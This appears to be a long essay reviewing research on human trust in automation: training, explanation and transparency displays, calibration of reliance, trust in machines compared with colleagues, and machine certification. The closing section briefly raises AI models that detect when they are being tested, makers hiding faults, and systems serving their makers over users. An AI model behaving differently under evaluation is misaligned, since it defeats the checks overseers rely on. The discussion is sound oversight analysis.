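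The training would have to be equally positive about ARS in every group, because an enthusiastic course could raise trust without improving anyone's understanding. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) found that even subtle differences in what people were told affected what they expected of a car's driver assistance. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that all 90 participants drove the same vehicle. Half were told that its system was called "AutonoDrive" and had upbeat training about its capabilities, while the rest were told that it was called "DriveAssist" and learned more about its limits. The first group came away more confident, sometimes too confident.

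Finding enough signallers would be difficult. The trial would need about 130 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average benefit of half a standard deviation from learning the rules. It would need about 500 to have the same chance of detecting a difference between screens if the benefit were half a standard deviation on the present screen and zero on the new one. Measuring each signaller's performance before the training as well, and adjusting for it, would reduce the 500 to about 180 if the scores before and after had a correlation of 0.8.

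## Do explanations help people decide when to rely on a machine?

The British signallers had to work out what ARS would do next because their screens didn't show it. Designers could display the next route and the reason for it. Many researchers expect such displays to help people rely on machines at the right times, but the evidence is mixed, partly because "explanation" covers several kinds of information.

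An operator can learn four kinds of information from a machine's display or from its makers. The table shows them for a machine that inspects welds, with the sense of understanding each one serves.

| Information | Example | What the operator understands better |
|---|---|---|
| Limits, given in advance | It often misjudges thin plate | What the machine will do, especially when it will err |
| Current state and intentions | It is about to reject weld 41 | What the machine will do next |
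| Confidence | It gives a 70 percent chance that this weld is sound | How likely this output is to be right, which is a small part of what the machine will do |
| Reasons for one output | It rejected this weld because of a dark line near the edge | Why the machine did it |

None of these requires the operator to know how the machine works inside, although a warning about its limits may briefly explain a cause, such as shiny thin plate dazzling the camera.

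### More trust or better judgement

An explanation can make people accept more of a machine's advice, both right and wrong. It can also help them tell right advice from wrong. Either effect can raise accuracy, so a study that reports only accuracy may not show which one occurred.

Suppose an inspector makes 200 decisions with a machine's advice. Each decision has only two options, so rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer. The table compares an explanation that merely reassures the inspector with one that helps them spot errors.

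| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions if the machine is right 150 times | Correct decisions if the machine is right 80 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 50% | 145 | 124 |
| Reassuring explanation | 90% | 60% | 155 | 120 |
| Informative explanation | 80% | 30% | 155 | 148 |

With the better machine, each explanation adds ten correct decisions. With the worse one, the reassuring explanation reduces the number of correct decisions, while the informative one increases it greatly. Researchers could not tell from trust ratings which explanation improves decisions, since either could raise the ratings. They have to report how often people accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice.

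### Warnings about limits

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, asked students to judge, with help from an automated aid, whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable versions of it. Explaining why the aid might err prevented this distrust, but it increased trust and reliance even when that trust was unwarranted.

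Explaining why a machine makes errors seems to reassure people, since an error with a known cause may look like an exception. But the explanation helps them sort good advice from bad only if they can see when the cause is present. For example, an inspector can see that a plate is thin, but usually can't see that a sensor is noisy.

Kraus and colleagues tested a warning of this kind in a driving simulator in 2019. In their second experiment, 47 people rode in an automated car on a motorway while playing a game on a tablet. For about half of them, the automation malfunctioned partway through and the car pulled over. The researchers had told some drivers beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could interfere with the sensors. These drivers had also experienced a malfunction during practice.

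Among drivers without this preparation, the malfunction lowered average trust from 5.60 to 5.13 on a seven-point scale, and trust recovered to 5.55 with further driving. Among the prepared drivers, trust barely changed, from 5.75 to 5.67. The groups had only 11 and 12 people, and the researchers tested each group's trend separately instead of testing whether the trends differed.

Steady trust may be reasonable here, because a driver who already expects occasional malfunctions learns little from one. But the warning had not significantly lowered trust before the main drive, when prepared drivers averaged 5.19 and the others 5.33. It seems to have made the malfunction less of a shock without making the car seem less reliable. The experiment measured trust with questionnaires, so it doesn't show whether prepared drivers watched the road more closely near white trucks, which would be the main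 practical benefit of the warning.

### Displays of plans, reasons and predictions

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed a model called *Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency*, which describes what an autonomous system should show its operator. They built on the engineer Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand what it means and predict what will happen next. Chen's model has three corresponding levels of information, which an autopilot's display could provide.

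1. **Current state, goals and proposed actions.** The display shows that the aircraft is climbing to 8,000 feet.
2. **Reasoning.** It adds that the autopilot has slowed the climb because of ice on the wings.
3. **Projections and their uncertainty.** It adds that the aircraft should reach 8,000 feet in four minutes, or later if more ice forms.

Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, notes that Chen and colleagues do not think all three levels of transparency are always necessary. An operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely result. Leaving out the reasons would suit people who think it is enough for a machine's behaviour to be predictable and correctable.

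The best-known test of the model is by Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed unmanned vehicles on simulated missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Every participant did eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the recommended plan was wrong in three of the eight missions at each level.

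The basic display showed only the plans. The next added the agent's reasoning about factors such as speed and the vehicles' capabilities. The fullest also showed what was uncertain, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the figures Bhaskara reports, and the last column combines them for five right recommendations and three wrong ones.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions overall |
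|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 45% | 68% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 33% | 80% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 19% | 86% |

With the extra information, participants accepted more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. Adding information about uncertainty made little difference to how they handled right advice but helped them reject wrong advice. They also trusted the agent's recommendations more with the fullest display than with the basic one. They took no longer to decide and did not report a heavier workload.

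The task was well suited to explanations. When the agent was wrong, it was because it had not taken into account outside information, such as the commander's intentions or new intelligence, which participants received in messages. Participants who could see what the agent had used could notice what was missing. The displayed information was also always accurate. Explanations would help less if the operator had no information beyond the machine's, or if the display misrepresented the machine's reasoning.

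Other early experiments gave less consistent results. In one by Wright and colleagues, an agent recommended changes to a convoy's route. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the agent gave a short reason, such as dense fog in the area, but this benefit disappeared when the display also showed how old that information was. Its age was relevant, but people may not have known how to interpret it. In a second experiment, where participants had more information about their surroundings, the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency.

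Showing uncertainty has had particularly unpredictable effects. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) describes a follow-up to Mercado's experiment in which information about uncertainty helped people reject wrong advice but did not significantly raise their trust. In experiments with a small robot that accompanied soldiers, adding this information had no clear advantage. Barnes and colleagues concluded that researchers still had to find out which settings and formats make it helpful.

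### Newer tests of transparency

Several recent Australian experiments used a task much like Mercado's. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), an aid that was right 75 percent of the time recommended an unmanned vehicle for each mission. Showing people more about how the aid had reached its recommendation helped them accept right advice and tell it from wrong advice. Showing them the aid's confidence did not help them use the aid more accurately. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) also found that greater transparency helped, but that giving people feedback on how well calibrated their trust was did not.

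*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) reports a benefit of 0.43 standard deviations in the group's earlier experiments. That figure seems to describe differences between each person's results with the two displays. If those differences are normally distributed, about two in three people would use the aid more accurately with the fuller display, and the rest would do the same or worse.

These experiments are more encouraging than the wider literature. In a meta-analysis of ten studies, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Some forms of transparency may still help. Researchers have used the word for displays as different as a robot's battery level and a full account of its reasoning, so an average over them is weak evidence about any one display.

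*Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) tested an aid called Caskade that recommended manoeuvres to 56 people, some of whom had a transparent display. On the eight trials in which its advice was wrong, people with the transparent display followed it 60.6 percent of the time and the others 51.3 percent, a difference that was not significant. The data are compatible with the transparent display lowering that rate by up to about 8 percentage points or raising it by up to about 26, so this study alone can't rule out either a modest benefit or serious harm. Overall, people followed right advice 75.3 percent of the time and wrong advice 56.6 percent.

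### Reasons for a single piece of AI advice

In the vehicle experiments, people could check the agent's reasons against their own information. Explanations of machine-learning systems often show which inputs most influenced an output, which is harder to check. The best-known experiments from 2021 had discouraging results.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had people estimate apartment prices with help from a statistical model. People who could see how a simple model calculated its prices were better at predicting its estimates. But seeing the calculation made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information overloaded people, while Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*,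 attributed the effect to automation bias, a tendency to defer to automated advice.

Bansal and colleagues tested explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), using an AI system about as accurate as the people it advised. People did better with the system's advice than without it, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

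Bansal and colleagues also noted that earlier studies had found explanations helpful only where the AI system alone outperformed both the person and the pair. In that situation, accepting more advice raises accuracy even if people are no better at spotting errors, as the example of the 200 decisions shows. Some explanations may therefore have seemed to help only because they reassured people.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that people and AI systems working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Giving people explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference to this result. The experiments varied widely, so particular kinds of explanation may still help.

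Kraft and colleagues list several findings that suggest what might matter. In a study of X-ray reading, explanations that pointed to features of the image helped radiologists more than comparisons with typical examples did. In another study, explanations helped less experienced clinicians but not experts. Buçinca and colleagues found that people often followed wrong suggestions unless the interface made them think about the case themselves.

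### Scoring sleep recordings

According to Kraft and colleagues, only about 5 percent of evaluations of explainable AI test explanations on professionals doing their own work. Their own study did so with eight professional sleep scorers, who each searched about twelve hours of recordings for arousals, brief disturbances that help doctors diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. Experts often disagree about where arousals occur.

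The scorers worked without help, with an AI system that only marked likely arousals, or with a transparent version of it. The transparent version could show the system's confidence, the threshold at which it marked an arousal, and the signals that contributed most to its decision. Scorers used the AI from the start or to check their work afterwards.

Scorers with AI help did significantly better than scorers alone when measured against the clinical scoring that the team had used to train the AI. When scorers used the AI as a final check, their median score for finding individual arousals was about 30 percent higher with the transparent version than with the opaque one. Most participants still preferred having help from the start, which was faster. Participants overwhelmingly favoured transparency, and seven of the eight were willing to adopt the system with minor changes or none.

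The scorers' preference for transparency doesn't show whether they could tell the AI's mistakes from its correct marks. The improvement in scores is better evidence, since both versions used the same underlying model. Scorers may have removed more false alarms, as the developers intended when they set the system to miss few arousals and left the experts to deal with the extra false ones. But scorers who simply accepted more of the AI's marks would also move closer to the scoring on which it was trained.

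Scorers also took longer with the transparent version, and the extra time they spent looking at each event may have helped as much as the explanation. That version combined several kinds of information, so the comparison doesn't show which kinds scorers needed. The 30 percent figure is promising, but the study had only eight participants and needs to be repeated.

### A trivia tournament with AI teammates

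Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied reliance among people who wanted to win. They ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. In one part of the game, the players first agreed on an answer without AI help. They then saw answers from two AI agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer.

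The players answered before they saw the AI's advice, which makes it possible to see how the AI changed each answer. It also made them think first, much like the approach recommended in Buçinca's work. Teams with AI help did better than either people or AI alone. They missed a chance to adopt a correct AI answer 3.9 percent of the time, and replaced their own correct answer with a wrong AI one 1.7 percent of the time.

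Agreement from an AI agent misled players more than persuasion did. When one agent repeated the players' wrong answer, they failed to switch to a correct suggestion in 64.5 percent of cases. Working out an answer before seeing advice may protect people from bad advice, but it also gives them an answer they may be reluctant to give up.

Some explanations did help. Explanations are most useful when they give the reader something to check. When an explanation cited specific clues in the question, players abandoned wrong answers 12 percent more often. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. An agent called RodeRunner reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon. Anyone following its explanation could redo the arithmetic and get nitrogen.

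Coherent reasoning and a proper grasp of the question were signs that an AI answer was right, but players did not always look for them. They were swayed by surface similarity to the question and by quotations, though an agent can quote a question accurately and still misunderstand it. The researchers did not assign explanations at random, and agents that cited clues well may have differed in other ways, so the 12 percent may not be entirely due to the explanations. The agents also ran on models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Current models make fewer mistakes, but the tournament doesn't show whether their remaining mistakes come with less convincing explanations.

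### Why a confidence score may not settle a disagreement

RodeRunner reported 93 percent confidence in the wrong answer, carbon, while an agent that correctly answered nitrogen reported 87 percent. More generally, when players and AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to choose between their answers worked little better than chance. Gor and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated confidence scores.

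Even a well-calibrated confidence score can mislead when a person and a machine disagree. Suppose a machine reports 90 percent confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 90 right. A person also gets 90 right, and their errors are independent of the machine's. They will both be right on about 81 questions and both wrong on about one, and each will be the only one right on about nine. So when exactly one of them is right, it is the machine only half the time, even though it reported 90 percent confidence.

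If the person gets only 60 right, the machine alone will be right on 36 questions and the person alone on six. With the same confidence score, the machine is then six times as likely as the person to be right when they disagree. Operators can use a confidence score to judge how often the machine will be right, but in a disagreement they also need to know how often they are right themselves.

A score is most useful when it drops sharply on wrong outputs, much as the informative voice in the submarine experiment rose in pitch on every error.

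### Testing information against reassurance

Some studies never check whether people's trust is correct. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea about a system they had used. People who trusted their system more also reported better calibrated trust (standardised coefficient 0.631). But the survey measured calibration by asking people whether their trust matched the system's performance, and someone who badly overtrusts a system would probably say yes. Rehman acknowledges this limitation, and the result should not count as evidence that explanations improve calibration.

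A better test would include a sham explanation, as drug trials include a placebo. The sham would be as long and fluent as the real explanation but contain nothing that helps people judge whether the output is right. If people accepted advice equally often with both, the real explanation would only be reassuring them. If they accepted wrong advice less often with the real one, and right advice at least as often, they would be using the information in it.

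Researchers would tell separate groups about the machine's limits, its intentions, its confidence or its reasons, since a display that combined these couldn't show which one helped. They would also vary how often the machine is right. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) already tests two levels of transparency at each of two levels of reliability. If an explanation helps people using a reliable machine but harms those using an unreliable one, it is probably raising trust in general. Researchers should also plant some errors that an attentive operator could detect from the explanation and others that the explanation gives no sign of.

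Such an experiment would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point change in how often people follow wrong advice. The number is this high because people in the Caskade study, which had about 28 in each group, varied widely in how often they followed wrong advice. Fewer people would be needed if each one received more than eight wrong recommendations, or worked both with and without explanations.

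### Handing over before there is an answer

A machine's reasons and confidence for a particular output come too late to help an operator who must decide in advance whether to delegate. The other part of the trivia game tested this kind of decision. Any player or AI agent could interrupt a question to answer it, but each team had only one attempt, and a wrong answer could lose the team five points. Teams could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering, but they had to decide before hearing the question.

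One AI agent interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team muted the agent for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AI teammates than they would have by leaving them on. The agents' answers were right about 71 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the players' answers, so an agent that was usually right could still use up a better player's chance to answer.

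Teams made 73 percent of their muting decisions later than a player with perfect foresight would have. Some delay was unavoidable, because the teams knew nothing about the agents at first and had to see them fail. They muted agents up to 30 percent more often on subjects where AI did poorly, such as music and spatial reasoning. A list of each agent's weak subjects could have let them mute agents on those subjects from the first question. Muted agents could still offer answers in the other part of the game, where players could read their explanations and decide for themselves.

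## How far a machine can be trusted as a competent colleague is

The quiz players knew nothing about their AI teammates at first and had to learn by watching them fail. People usually know more about a human colleague from the start. An airline captain may let a first officer land the aircraft even if the two have never met. The captain can't see into the first officer's mind, but knows that they have trained, hold a licence and have a record of safe flights, and may have heard about them from other pilots. The captain can also ask questions, notice whether the first officer admits to being unsure, and expect them to be held accountable for a serious mistake.

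In 1983 the sociologist Bernard Barber described trust as a set of expectations. Jieun Lee explains in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) that Barber's expectation of competence can involve expert knowledge, technical skill or routine performance. For example, a patient expects a surgeon to know anatomy, to cut and stitch well, and to wash their hands every time. Barber also described an expectation of responsibility, which sometimes means putting another person's interests before one's own. A responsible surgeon advises against an unnecessary operation even if they would earn money from it.

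Most of the grounds for trusting a colleague have some counterpart in a machine.

| What people go by | Counterpart in a machine | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Training and licence | Development, testing and certification | Yes for aircraft equipment, but the usual methods suit learning software poorly |
| Record | Test results and logs of use | Yes, though an update can make them out of date |
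| Other people's word | Other operators' experience | Yes, and it may tell an operator more, because copies of one version are alike |
| Answers to questions | Explanations, or a conversation with a language model | Partly, but the answer may not reflect how the machine reached its output |
| Admissions of ignorance | Low confidence scores and requests for help | Partly, but a machine can be confident and wrong |
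| Accountability | None in the machine itself | Only for its makers and operators |

Muir, who applied Barber's ideas to automation, linked competence to the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's distinction between skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. These are roughly practised actions, known procedures and reasoning about unfamiliar problems. An autopilot is very good at the first two, but it can't reason about a problem its designers did not foresee. Language models can have the opposite weakness, solving hard mathematics problems but miscounting the mugs in a picture.

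In people, these abilities usually go together. A captain who hears a first officer explain a difficult approach well can assume the officer can also read an altimeter. With a machine, the operator needs separate evidence for each ability.

### Does trust in a machine grow as trust in a person does?

*Trust in close relationships* (Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, 1985) proposed that trust between partners has three components that develop in order. People first find that their partner behaves consistently (*predictability*). They then come to see the partner as a reliable person (*dependability*). Finally, they feel sure the partner will keep caring for them, whatever happens (*faith*).

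Muir expected trust in machines to be based first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith, but the experiments in *Trust in automation. Part II* suggested the reverse. Faith was the best predictor of operators' overall trust at first, followed by dependability and then predictability. A plausible reason is that a new operator has seen little of the machine and can only guess how it will cope.

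Neither order has strong evidence. Rempel, in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, calls the 1985 study "seriously under-powered" and its results preliminary. It surveyed established couples, so it could test whether the three components were distinct but not the order in which they develop. *The Constructs of Trust in Close Interpersonal Relationships* found the same components among 605 people, which again supports the components more than the order. Rempel adds that there is still little research on how trust between people develops.

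For machines, the best evidence comes from attempts to repeat Muir and Moray's work. Jieun Lee describes the first, which Lee, Yamani and colleagues published in 2021. Twelve male students in Japan ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant with an automatic pump. Three let the main vat run empty and crashed the plant, so the analysis covered the other nine. The table shows how much of the variation in overall trust each rating accounted for by itself.

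| When operators rated the pump | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| After first using its automatic mode | 42% | 90% | 45% |
| After the first training session | 83% | 92% | 69% |
| After the last training session | 42% | 86% | 26% |
| After the last run with a fault-free pump | 69% | 90% | 52% |

Dependability was the best predictor throughout, but with only nine people, these figures are very uncertain. For the first row, the data are compatible with a true figure from about 59 to 98 percent for dependability, and from almost zero to 85 percent for faith.

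The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. The researchers measured dependability by asking how far operators could count on the pump to do its job, and overall trust by asking how far they trusted it. These are nearly the same question, so it isn't surprising that the answers agreed. Faith between partners is a feeling of emotional security, but in the milk plant it meant something quite different, because the operators rated how well the pump would cope with other states of the system in the future.

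Responsibility lost its moral meaning in the same way. Barber meant a duty to other people, whereas the questionnaire asked whether the pump performed the task its designers intended. In the replication, responsibility predicted trust better than competence did in eight of the nine versions of the plant, although Muir and Moray had found that competence mattered more. The competence questions asked almost the same thing, whether the pump performed its function properly, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.79, so the result does not show that the students thought the pump had duties.

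*Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports two more experiments, one with engineering students like those in the original study. Dependability was again the best predictor of trust at first, and predictability and faith became important later. Three replications have now failed to find the leap of faith that Muir and Moray reported, though all three used a simulated pasteuriser.

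In another experiment in Jieun Lee's thesis, also with engineering students, dependability was the best predictor at most stages, but faith was the best predictor when participants felt that they understood how all parts of the plant worked. Someone who thinks they know how a pump works has some basis for guessing how it will behave in new conditions. But if they misunderstand the pump, they may be confident about how it will behave in conditions where nobody has tested it.

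### Expecting machines to be perfect

Trust seems to be less closely tied to delegation when people think their partner is human. The second experiment in *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) suggests a reason besides shared responsibility. Delegation to a supposed human partner also depended heavily on how trustworthy people thought they appeared to that partner, which was not an important factor with a machine.

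Operators may find it easier to act on an honest opinion of a machine than of a colleague, because they don't need to impress the machine. With colleagues, a junior doctor may keep a difficult task to avoid looking incapable, or hand it over to avoid looking reckless. The machine's advantage could shrink if machines begin to assess their users. Sheridan suggests that future automation could model how far to trust each user, and might disable some options for a user who seems likely to get into trouble.

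People can also judge machines more harshly than they judge each other. In three experiments published in 2002, Dzindolet and colleagues gave nearly 275 students a visual detection task. The students said they favoured automated aids over human ones, but they were more likely to disuse the automated aids. The researchers attributed this to a "perfect automation" schema, an expectation that machines will be almost perfect, which even a few errors can contradict.

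If an operator expects a machine to be flawless, a single error could sharply reduce the operator's trust in it. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the machine is flawless and a 10 percent chance that it is broken and right only half the time. The operator then expects it to be right 95 percent of the time. A single error rules out a flawless machine, so that estimate falls to 50 percent.

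Now suppose the operator thinks a colleague has a 90 percent chance of being good, meaning right 95 percent of the time, and a 10 percent chance of being poor, meaning right only half the time. The operator's estimate of the chance that the colleague is right starts lower, at 90.5 percent, but one error reduces it only to about 71 percent, because good colleagues make mistakes too.

It is sometimes correct to judge a machine's error more harshly than a human colleague's. If a conventional program adds two numbers wrongly, it will probably do so every time, and so will every other copy. But an operator who abandons a learned system after its first error may go back to a worse method.

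### Where a colleague and a machine differ

People can foresee many of a colleague's errors because they make the same kinds of error themselves. A pilot knows that another pilot may be slow at the end of a long night or may confuse two similar switches. Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that hidden human thought processes are stable and much the same from person to person, because they evolved over a long time in similar environments. AI systems change quickly, learn from different data and have different goals, so an operator's own thinking is a poor guide to how they will behave. Wood's comparison with dogs is limited for a similar reason, since people can recognise a dog's fear more easily than a fault in software.

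Unfamiliar errors also have an advantage, because two partners who make the same mistakes cannot catch each other's. If a pilot misses 10 faults in every 100 and a colleague misses the same 10, the colleague adds nothing as a check. If a machine also misses 10 but its misses are unrelated to the pilot's, only about one fault in 100 will get past both of them. A machine could therefore be more useful than a human colleague for checking work, even though it could be worse to delegate to because its errors are harder to foresee.

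A machine also differs from a human colleague in having no motives. Rempel describes a study with Paul Miller that followed trust in couples over two years. Changes in trust depended less on what partners did in a conflict than on the motives people attributed to them. Someone who believes that a colleague meant well may trust them as much as before, even after a bad mistake. With a machine, the nearest equivalent to a motive is the cause of the error, as when the F-16 pilots blamed Auto-GCAS faults on hardware. The cause can be better evidence than a motive, because engineers can inspect the hardware.

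A driving licence also depends on what people have in common. If a driver makes no serious mistakes in a 40-minute test, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence only that the driver makes fewer than about 4.5 such mistakes an hour. Examiners can use such a short test because they already know a great deal about human drivers. Millions of people have passed similar tests and gone on to drive tolerably well on roads and in weather that their tests didn't cover. The test mainly has to identify the candidates who are not ready to do the same.

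If a new kind of machine passed the same driving test as a person, there would be no earlier drivers like it to judge it by. It might handle every junction on the test route and then fail at another with an unusual sign. But evidence builds up quickly once the machine is in use. The records of 10,000 cars running the same software are direct evidence about the next car that runs it, and much stronger evidence than 10,000 people's records would be about one particular driver.

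### Is it unfair to ask more of machines?

Wood points out that people trust colleagues whose minds they can't see into, so it may seem unfair to demand that machines be transparent. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, make the fullest case that this is a double standard. They accept that transparency is desirable, but think critics overestimate how transparent people are.

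A loan officer can give reasons for turning down an applicant even though the decision may have depended on the first few seconds of the meeting and on how well the applicant was dressed. People are often mistaken about their own motives and think up reasons afterwards. Others still accept these reasons because they are the kind people use to justify actions.

Zerilli and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining behaviour. The *physical stance* uses physics and chemistry, the *design stance* describes how the parts work together, and the *intentional stance* uses beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, the intentional stance explains it well, while an account of her brain cells would not help someone who wants to know her reasons. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of a machine's decisions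 should generally use the intentional stance too.

They criticise a British House of Lords committee, which in 2018 opposed using any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. Such a rule might keep accurate systems out of the fields that could gain most from them.

*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) defends the double standard with two arguments. The first uses the Boeing 737 MAX. Described in terms of beliefs and desires, its flight control software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. This description leaves out what engineers most needed to know, that the design let a single faulty sensor produce the false belief. The second argument is that engineers can usually examine and change a machine's design far more easily than anyone can examine or change a brain.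 The paper concludes that people bear more responsibility for a machine's decisions than for those of other people, and should by default demand more transparency from machines than from each other.

They also argue that some systems can be explained only at the level of design, because the intentional stance does not fit them at all. They imagine an image-recognition network with 1,200 inputs that detects dogs. One of its decisive features might be a product of powers and roots of several pixel values, which corresponds to no belief a person could put into words. A second program might translate the feature into ordinary terms, but nobody could be sure the translation was faithful.

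The 737 MAX argument is convincing for engineers and investigators, who have to find and correct faults. It applies less to pilots, since the Lion Air crew could have learned what they needed to know about MCAS without studying its software. People can reasonably demand more transparency from a machine than from a colleague without requiring every operator to study the machine's inner workings.

The argument about the dog detector is weaker because a complete description of the network may be no more useful than a complete description of a brain. An engineer could write down the formula for every feature and still not know which photographs the network will get wrong.

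Hill accepts for the sake of argument that people and machines are equally opaque, but argues that trust should depend on whether their hidden processes are stable, uniform and safe. Some writers fear that an AI system could pursue its instructions in a way that destroys humanity, and plausible explanations would not rule this out. A more everyday worry is that AI systems could discriminate in ways that are less familiar and better hidden than a loan officer's prejudices.

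Hill concludes that AI should be more transparent, but the argument allows for trust based on a good record. Hill grants that AI and people might not differ in any relevant way if there were one kind of AI that changed as slowly as people do, and if long observation had shown its hidden processes to be as predictable as theirs. A machine that stays the same for years in one job comes closer to this than a model that its maker replaces every few months.

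The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes researchers who think people are deluded in believing they understand human decision-makers. They warn that holding algorithms to stricter standards than people could harm society when the algorithms are more accurate. The magazine adds that this argument requires clear evidence of greater accuracy, so the dispute depends on how well the algorithms have been tested.

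### Trust or mere reliance

Some philosophers hold that people can rely on a machine, in the broad sense of counting on it, but cannot trust it. In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier illustrated the distinction with Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept late, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. On this view, trust is something that another person can betray, and an autopilot that fails has not betrayed its pilot.

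Rempel defines trust much more broadly, as confidence that the future will unfold as expected, and concludes that people can trust almost anything, including a self-driving car. Lee and See also use a definition that allows for trust in machines. The disagreement is therefore partly about how to define trust, but Barber's two expectations show why it matters.

An operator can expect competence from a machine in much the same sense as from a colleague, and can test for it, but can't expect responsibility in the same way. A good colleague who sees a job going wrong will often speak up, even if nobody asked them to watch for that problem, because they care about the result or their reputation. A machine will give a warning only if its makers designed or trained it to do so. It also has no interests of its own to put aside, but its makers do. For example, a navigation program that sends drivers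 past shops that pay its maker may have an excellent record of arrivals, but it is not working entirely for the driver. The expectation of responsibility therefore has to apply to the company that makes the program.

Sheridan predicts that as machines become more intelligent, trust in them will come to resemble trust in people. The concept paper, which reports no experiments, applies six moral qualities from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt to automation. Loyalty means how well a machine remembers each user's style of supervision and adapts to it. Fairness includes being consistent and not demanding more speed or skill than the user has. These features would be useful, but the words mean something different when applied to machines, as "responsibility" did with the pump. A machine could have all of these features and still serve its maker's interests at the user's expense.

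### What a licence for a machine would have to test

Licensing a machine could give operators some of the assurance they have about a qualified colleague. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons et al., 2017) explains why existing certification was hard to extend to machines that learn or make their own decisions. Some aviation standards implied that safety-critical software must always give the same output for the same input. Software that adapts during use breaks this rule. Testers also checked components separately before testing the whole system, but could not try every combination of failures.

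In a 2012 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, said that certification would have to prove competence at the task as well as safety. For example, a delivery robot that never leaves its garage is safe, but it isn't competent because it delivers nothing.

To test a machine's competence, examiners would have to check how far its skill carries over to related tasks, which a human licence largely takes for granted. They could let the maker of a weld inspection machine prepare it for steel and aluminium, then add titanium to the examination without warning. If the machine scored 96 percent on the familiar metals and 94 on titanium, there would be some reason to expect good work on other related tasks. If it scored 60 on titanium, the licence should cover only the metals it had done well on. Examiners should also repeat questions and vary them slightly,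 because some models get a question right once and then get a close variant wrong.

Some test cases should be impossible to judge, such as welds in badly blurred photographs, which a competent inspector would send back. The examiners would count how many of these the machine sent back, and how often it sent back clear photographs that it should have judged. Both counts matter, since a machine that sent everything back would never give a wrong answer. If the machine works in real time, it must also request help early enough for someone to give it.

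A licence should also cover the machine and its operator together. Lyons and colleagues note that certifiers of remotely piloted aircraft relied heavily on the pilot to deal with risks that tests had not covered. This can become circular if the pilot relies on the machine because it is certified. Suppose a machine fails once in 1,000 hours, and the certifier assumes that pilots will catch 99 failures out of 100. Only one failure in 100,000 hours should then get through. If the certificate reassures pilots and they catch only half, one will get through every 2,000 hours, 50 times as many. Examiners would need to watch typical operators who are used to the machine, because newcomers may check it more carefully.

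The licence would have to cover one version of the machine, and the maker would have to renew it after any update that could affect the tested skills. Lyons and colleagues describe proposals for continuous certification, in which the machine checks its behaviour against set limits while it runs, adjusts it to stay within them and reports to the operator. This would help with limits that designers can state exactly, such as a minimum height, but less with a misjudged weld, because a machine that makes that error probably cannot recognise it.

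Examinations alone would not be enough for AI models that can tell when someone may be testing them. Examiners would also have to check samples of ordinary work, as hospitals do with junior doctors. A new version could start on tasks where a person reviews every result, and the licensing authority could allow it more freedom as its record grew.

The authority would also need to be able to withdraw the licence. The machine's maker would have good reason to fear this, as a pilot might. When one pilot loses a licence, an airline has to replace one person, but if a version of an autopilot lost its licence, every aircraft that uses it would have to stop using it on the same day. The maker would therefore have a strong reason to hide faults unless the authority treated prompt reports leniently, in which case it would have a strong reason to report them early.
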